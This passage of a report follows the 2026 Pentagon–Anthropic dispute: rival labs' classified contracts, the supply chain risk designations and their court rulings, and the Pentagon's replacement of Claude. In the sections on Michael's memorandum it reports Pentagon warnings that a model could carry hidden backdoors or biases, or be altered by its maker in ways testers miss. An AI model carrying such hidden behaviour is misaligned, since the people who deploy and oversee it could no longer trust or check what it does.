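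OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI rejected the wording and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. Its spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about this document, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document "was not the final version". The lawyer promised to provide the correct version but gave no date.

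OpenAI's account could easily be true, since government offices sometimes release the wrong file, but even on that account the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. Bliss's statement leaves open whether the phrase was in an earlier contract that is no longer active, but Evans's denial covers that too. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, with all the text beneath it blacked out. If the government released that text, it would probably settle the matter.

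Heidy Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none, but the request may have had a legitimate purpose. A military buyer has good reason to want fewer mistaken refusals, like those Anthropic reduced in Claude Gov. The document's definition does not distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones, so a model built to it would leave OpenAI relying on its classifiers and staff to stop the drones over the coast.

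### xAI, Google and the agreements of May

Google amended its contract on 27 April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The terms are secret, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from a report in The Information. According to a source quoted in that report and relayed by Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The source also said that Google had no veto over how the government uses the models.

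Google gave up more technical control than OpenAI. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

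| Company | Permitted use on classified networks | Wording on surveillance and weapons | Control of safeguards | Text made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of weapons where rules require human control | OpenAI, by its own account | Extracts, and a heavily redacted amendment |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Neither "without appropriate human oversight and control", as reported | Google adjusts them when the government asks, as reported | None |
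| xAI | "All lawful use" | None reported | Unknown | None |

In February, after an internal ethics review, Google did withdraw from one military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A company has much more control at that stage than after supplying a general-purpose model, because it can see exactly what the customer wants to build.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Some of the eight companies mainly supply computing rather than models of their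 own. Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, when Warren wrote to Hegseth.

Some of the companies in the announcement were still settling the details of their contracts, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay for them. Michael said that relying on one partner had been "irresponsible" and that the department now had several, including suppliers of open-source models. As with Llama, the developer of an open model cannot block any use of it once the Pentagon runs its own copy.

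Approval took time even for unclassified work. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

None of the eight companies' full contracts for classified work is public. Warren asked Hegseth to provide all of them by 20 July and to say whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower language that it had withheld from Anthropic. The answer would help settle the argument about OpenAI, which said it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. The Google and xAI papers that The Intercept obtained contain no section on "System Oversight", but this is weak evidence about the two companies'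 classified deals because the papers came from earlier stages.

### How employees responded

Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. Tillipman credits OpenAI's amendment of 2 March to the public reaction, which included the letter and a user boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce it. The employees and users did not stop the deal, but they probably helped get terms on commercial data into the contract.

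At least one OpenAI employee resigned over the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics, left in early March. The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026) later corrected early reports that she was the head of robotics. She wrote that AI had "an important role in national security", but that OpenAI had announced the agreement before it had sufficiently defined the guardrails, according to Michigan Public (2026). She said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within three days of announcing the deal, which supports her complaint about haste.

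More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 9 March, hours after it sued the government. Writing in a personal capacity, they argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that in June, Google and OpenAI employees told the California district court about the risks of lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight. By then, their employers had agreed to terms that might permit such weapons.

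Google's employees had less success than in 2018. On 27 April, more than 560 of them published a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google amended its contract the same day. *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations* reported that the count later passed 600 and included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The Maven letter had gathered several times as many signatures over a period of weeks, when Google had no published policy on military AI. By 2026, Google had withdrawn its pledge on weapons, and OpenAI and xAI had already signed their own agreements.

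## March to December 2026: the supply chain risk designations in court

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different laws but for much the same reasons. A federal judge in California set one designation aside in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

### Two laws and two courts

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, arose from concern in Congress in 2010 that the globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through the equipment it bought. The law lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018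 law only in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). It has 60 days from the notice to file (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to split its challenge, and filed in both courts on 9 March.

| Point | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" a product so as to, for example, "deny" its function |
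| Required steps | Consult purchasing officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless national security makes the matter urgent; consider less intrusive measures |
| Reach for Anthropic | The Pentagon's national security systems, including items that contractors supply for them | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them |
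| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld 2 to 1 on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin's case was wider than the D.C. Circuit's, which covered only the § 4713 exclusion. Lin reviewed the § 3252 designation, President Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. In September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received a supply chain risk designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

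### Michael's memorandum

The case for both designations rests mainly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael. He dated it Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome on X.

Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors. He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. He said Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that a later version could contain an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that testers would struggle to find.

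In declarations responding to the warnings about shutdown and drift, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work say that the company cannot access a deployed model and that the model does not change by itself. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

The government's account changed as the case went on. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael wrote that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he mentioned only updates. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

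Their remaining concern, that a new version could have something harmful hidden in it, is more serious because tests cannot rule out every rare behaviour. But the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change, and it did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found tampering.

Other companies' models carry the same risk, so Michael needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular, and he gave four. He said the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law. It had asked for a role in approving operations, a claim that rests on the disputed conversation about missile defence. It had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Its leaders had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, almost certainly the raid in Venezuela.

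In Michael's account, a "potentially manageable" negotiation had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat". Nothing about Claude had changed. But a buyer who cannot fully inspect a product has to rely partly on the maker's goodwill, so the Pentagon could reasonably ask whether it still had Anthropic's goodwill. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon's loss of trust in Anthropic was enough to make the company a supply chain risk.

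### The interim rulings of March and April

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the judge decides the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. Lin wrote that the measures appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic, according to Tillman (2026) in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction.

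Anthropic did less well in Washington. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". But they also thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", and they set an early hearing for 19 May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

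The worry about judges managing a war seems overstated. Suspending the designation would not have required the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, although the Pentagon would have needed another way to keep Claude out of its contractors' work. The judges had better grounds for saying that the harm was contained. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 if all of them were in force, but Lin had already blocked most of them.

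With both rulings in effect, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still sell to other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, called the April ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness" and wrote that operational control belonged to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

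### The outside briefs

Outsiders overwhelmingly backed Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the D.C. Circuit docket includes supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed in both courts. Microsoft supported Anthropic in California in March, two months before it joined the Pentagon's classified agreements.

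TechNet and three other technology associations filed the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) in Washington. In California, trade associations told Lin that their members, who are government contractors, had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". Some members had already used Claude to help build products they sold to the government and had no clear guidance on what to do about it. The associations also feared that officials could treat any of their members the same way without findings or a hearing.

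Free-speech groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Cato Institute, filed an *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026). The cases they cited included *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court ruled against Rhode Island officials who had pressed distributors to drop books the officials disliked. Hegseth's ban on contractors similarly pressured Anthropic through its business partners.

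The Clearinghouse's docket lists only one outside brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Responding later to Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop relying on such a supplier, but it less clearly justifies a designation, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

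### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favour. To prove retaliation, its central claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that this speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures, and that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

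The government argued that the case was about Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not its speech. Lin disagreed, holding that Anthropic was speaking on a matter of public concern when it explained its red lines and the reasons for them, in private and in public. She found direct evidence of motive in the officials' statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed its conduct in the press among his reasons for distrusting it. The punishment also came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years by then, and no official had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute.

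Courts let the government restrict the speech of its own employees and contractors more than other people's, under a line of cases that began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* in 1968. Lin held that these cases did not help the government, because it had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that it would have lost even under their more lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

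Lin's reasoning is weakest on causation. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not sign. If Amodei had criticised the Pentagon just as loudly and then signed, Hegseth would very probably not have designated the company. The refusal was therefore a cause, but the speech may have been one too. Lin's best evidence that the speech mattered is that the department went further than it needed to if it only wanted different terms. It forbade every military contractor to deal with Anthropic, and it announced the punishment online before anyone had written the justification.

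Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before publicly stigmatizing it and taking away a legal right, such as eligibility for contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

Here Lin relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The judges required advance notice and disclosure of the unclassified evidence unless the government showed a particular need for urgency. Lin saw no such need in Anthropic's case. She thought advance notice would have let the company correct the mistaken belief that it could access deployed models.

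Lin read the definition in § 3252 as covering covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she wrote that a supplier does not become "a potential adversary of the United States" by asking questions or insisting on terms. In its original instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon had described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

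The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical notices that did not discuss less intrusive measures, such as removing Claude under ordinary purchasing rules. The Pentagon's own regulations called for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He said reorganisations had given his office responsibility for assessing AI, but he cited no change in the regulations.

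Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext, partly because officials had assembled nearly all the supporting documents after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and did not defend it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. But she cancelled the § 3252 designation and permanently barred the remaining agencies from carrying out the February orders. The Pentagon may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

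### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In their 6 May brief to the D.C. Circuit, government lawyers argued that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges at the hearing that the government could simply decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, Bloomberg Government reported.

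Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, sided with the government. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude in its systems presented a risk covered by the 2018 law. Katsas wrote the majority opinion in case No. 26-1049, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes its main passages.

Section 4713 covers a risk from "any person", whereas § 3252 requires an adversary. Most of the reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". The majority held that a person can manipulate a product without a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

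Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" for deployed models. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a sensible point, because the Pentagon wants new models within weeks of their release and so depends on its supplier's continued cooperation. But the Pentagon can test new versions and reject them, and could have protected itself this way while it looked for another supplier.

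The majority also accepted that no measure short of exclusion would be enough. Hegseth had chosen "a clean break", which spared the Pentagon from examining every use of Claude by each of its prime contractors. The judges thought that doing so would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

They held that any error in failing to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. However, Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, so his refusal three months later is weak evidence of what Anthropic could have achieved before he committed himself.

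The majority rejected the separate due process claim because it thought the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 180 days Pentagon offices had to remove Claude, although the ban on new purchases took effect immediately.

Finally, the majority found no retaliation. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation.

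Judge Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She read "manipulate" as describing subversion and deceit, because nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" do. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

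Suppose a company sells the Army a drone whose software will not let it fly over schools, and says so in the contract. The company has shaped the drone's operation to deny one of its possible functions. The Secretary could apparently treat that as a supply chain risk on the majority's reading, but on Henderson's he could do so only if the company had hidden the restriction or secretly added it later.

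The majority's reading of "any person" is the stronger one, since Congress could have written "adversary" again in 2018. Its reading of "manipulate" is harder to defend. Every AI developer decides how its model behaves, so the definition would cover almost all of them, and suppliers would depend mostly on the Secretary's restraint to avoid designation. OpenAI's safety stack, which can block a prompt on a classified network, seems to fit the definition more easily than Anthropic's two contractual limits did.

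### Where the courts disagree

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252's narrower definition. A company can be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other, so those parts of the two rulings are compatible. The courts also agree that Anthropic's public advocacy is protected speech. Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to access a deployed model, because the D.C. majority based its reasoning on future versions.

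The two courts disagree about why officials acted. Lin concluded from Michael's memorandum and Hegseth's post that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. Retaliation was easier to find in Lin's case because she was also judging Trump's order and the ban on contractors, which were much broader and full of hostile language. But her finding also covers the § 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day and for much the same reasons as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

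The courts also disagree about procedure. Lin found no urgency that excused the lack of notice, and she would not assume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The D.C. majority found that the government needed to act quickly and that the missing notice was harmless because Anthropic later failed to persuade Hegseth.

Neither court held that merely refusing a contract term is protected speech. Lin protected what Anthropic said about its refusal and its reasons, while the D.C. majority treated the refusal as conduct that the Pentagon could act on. Under both rulings, the Pentagon could stop buying from a company that rejected "any lawful use" without explanation. The D.C. ruling would apparently also allow a designation under § 4713, and Lin's reasoning on retaliation would not help the company much because it had said so little. A company that fears punishment for refusing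 therefore has some reason to explain itself publicly, even though Michael counted Anthropic's public explanation against it.

### The request for a rehearing and the other appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) sets out the petition's four arguments. Anthropic argued that the majority's definition gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. It said Hegseth had justified skipping the notice required by the 2018 law with "a single conclusory sentence" about urgency. On due process, it argued that an American company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which the D.C. Circuit has held are sometimes entitled to advance notice. Finally, it argued that the majority had overlooked the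 hostility in Hegseth's own words.

The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. A rehearing requires a majority vote of the court's active judges. Granting one would normally cancel the September judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

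The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. That court paused the appeal in April to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the case was still open in October. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a judgment like the one Lin issued in August, which would have given it until late October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mentioned no such appeal in its summary of 19 October. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation or notice while the September ruling stands, two appeals courts will have reached opposite conclusions about much the same events, a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case.

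## March to December 2026: who kept a say in military use

The Pentagon began replacing Claude long before the courts ruled. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations against Anthropic, which was a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied most of the replacements, while Anthropic kept talking to the rest of the government about its newest model.

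A company can have several kinds of influence over military use of its model, and it can have one without the others. It may have access to officials, or a formal role in advising them. Its contract may limit what the armed forces do with the model. It may also be able to see how they use the model, and to stop a use it objects to.

### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

On 5 March the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer, who oversees its computer networks, issued a memo giving every office 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the officer also used the memo to tell offices to take the products off the lists that Pentagon buyers choose from and to write the ban into current and future defence industry contracts. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove everything from Anthropic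 by 1 September, 180 days after the memo, as TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported.

Claude was hard to remove because so much other software relied on it. The Pentagon used the model mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported Emil Michael's account of when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. Engineers had to detach Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. An interviewee told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Models also fail in different ways, so an analyst who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would have to learn another model's.

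In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then being used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products would "probably" work with other language models in the future.

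The work went faster than those remarks suggested. On 10 September Michael told reporters that Maven and the Pentagon's other Palantir work had switched "months ago", and that the remaining 10% or so of classified work would follow by the end of the month. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

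Sankar's remark is the best public evidence that the Pentagon completed the switch, but it isn't conclusive. He knows Palantir's systems best, and according to Michael, those had switched long before. The last 10% may have been in other systems. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it met its September target.

Sankar said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can download and run itself. People who build applications in Palantir's software choose the model. Vincent reported that Michael said troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either.

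Both men have reasons to describe the switch as a success, and neither published test results. Michael was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude the Pentagon already had. The ban on new purchases took effect in March, so that version was presumably at least six months old.

One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent they can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Those restrictions would have limited a better model too.

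### Claude in the Iran campaign

According to *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026), CBS News reported in early March that the Pentagon had used Claude in its war with Iran after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. The Intercept, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for purposes including "target identification".

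The Pentagon's use of Claude in March did not defy Trump or Hegseth, because both had allowed it up to six months to phase Claude out. Reports that it used Claude "despite" their orders are therefore a little misleading.

The use probably did not breach Anthropic's terms either. They banned lethal autonomous warfare but permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, and a model that suggests targets to an officer is not choosing and attacking them by itself. How much the officer contributes is a separate question. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar denied that AI was picking the targets, and other people may review the plan before anyone fires. But a company would need to see what the planner did in that time to know whether a person was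 still making the decisions.

An American airstrike on the first day of the war, one of the most controversial of the conflict, killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. There is no reason to think he was being evasive, since Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. At the time, Anthropic still had stricter contractual limits than any its rivals are known to have obtained, but those limits did not let it find out whether Claude had played a part in the strike.

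### The contacts over Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software. The announcement came twelve days after a judge first blocked Trump's order against the company. Officials at several agencies had already received briefings, and government partners later got access to the model. Anthropic said it did not charge national security customers for its work securing critical software.

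On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the California district court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies that wanted to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

The court had by then suspended the order that kept civilian agencies from using Anthropic's products, which explains NASA's reported use. The reported use by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is harder to explain. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the designation that the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend covered the Pentagon's information systems. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*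 reports that Michael insisted, after a ruling against the government, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The NSA may have had an exemption, or its officials may not have counted free access as a purchase, but there is no public information on either possibility.

At least on paper, OpenAI had a weaker position at the agency than the company Hegseth had excluded, even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI said its services were unavailable there. A few weeks later, if the reports are right, the agency was using a model from the excluded company.

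Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a supposed saboteur. One possible explanation is that the projects are much less dangerous than relying on Claude in a command system during a battle, because an agency can run Mythos on a copy of some software, check the flaws it reports and delete the copy. A buyer might reasonably trust a company with only the safer work. But Michael's memo warned of hidden backdoors and a "hostile party", and an agency that believed this would probably not want the company's help finding weaknesses in sensitive software.

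These contacts show that Anthropic could still reach senior officials when it had something they wanted. They do not show that it regained any say over how the armed forces use AI, because the known talks were about cybersecurity. The latest contact was also about cybersecurity. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported similar findings in July, but those did not affect any system in use. Both companies told the US government about the December findings first, although by then OpenAI was a supplier of classified AI and Anthropic was officially designated a security risk.

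### The working group and other forums

The working group that OpenAI described on 2 March would have given companies a regular way to discuss military use with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to be "an important forum" for discussing new capabilities, privacy and national security.

By early December there was no public sign that the group had met, and no member list, report or recommendation had appeared. A formal advisory committee would normally have to announce its meetings, but an informal group could meet without doing so. The group may also have lapsed. OpenAI announced it while under heavy criticism, in the same post as its amended surveillance terms, and the Pentagon had less need of a joint forum after signing separate agreements with eight companies.

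Other parts of the government have created or strengthened channels of their own:

- In June Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*.
- In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)).
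- On 4 August Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review a draft framework for vetting advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that participation would be voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework.
- On 15 October a White House task force on AI held its first official meeting, adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risk. It has 120 days to finish its work and plans to consult model developers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

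All of these are separate from the Pentagon's working group. They mostly concern what a model can do and whether it is safe to release, and a company could do well in all of them without learning anything about how Central Command chooses targets. But they give Anthropic a place in national security discussions, which it might have been expected to lose after the Pentagon's designation.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

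Agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's order, according to internal messages that the government gave the California district court. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders. The General Services Administration, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, among others, cut off access. Lin's rulings later barred most agencies from carrying out the order but did not require any to return as customers, and it is unclear how many did.

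Private customers reacted too. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, warned that the designation could force other contractors to stop using Claude. Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups, told CNBC that ten of its companies had "backed off" using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He spoke within days of Hegseth's post, which had barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, but he mentioned only defence uses, so the ten companies reportedly did less than the post demanded. The count comes from one investor and includes no sum of money.

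The largest figure, Anthropic's estimate of billions of dollars in lost revenue, comes from the lawsuits. It depended on every measure staying in force, so it was never tested. The trade associations told Lin about damage that had already happened, but they gave no totals and were arguing on Anthropic's side.

The direct loss at the Pentagon looks small by comparison, since the department had committed just under $2 million to Anthropic, not counting whatever it paid through partners. Anthropic also gained some customers from the boycott of OpenAI. Nobody has published a figure for the net effect on Anthropic's revenue, so it is unknown, and I would not assume it was large.

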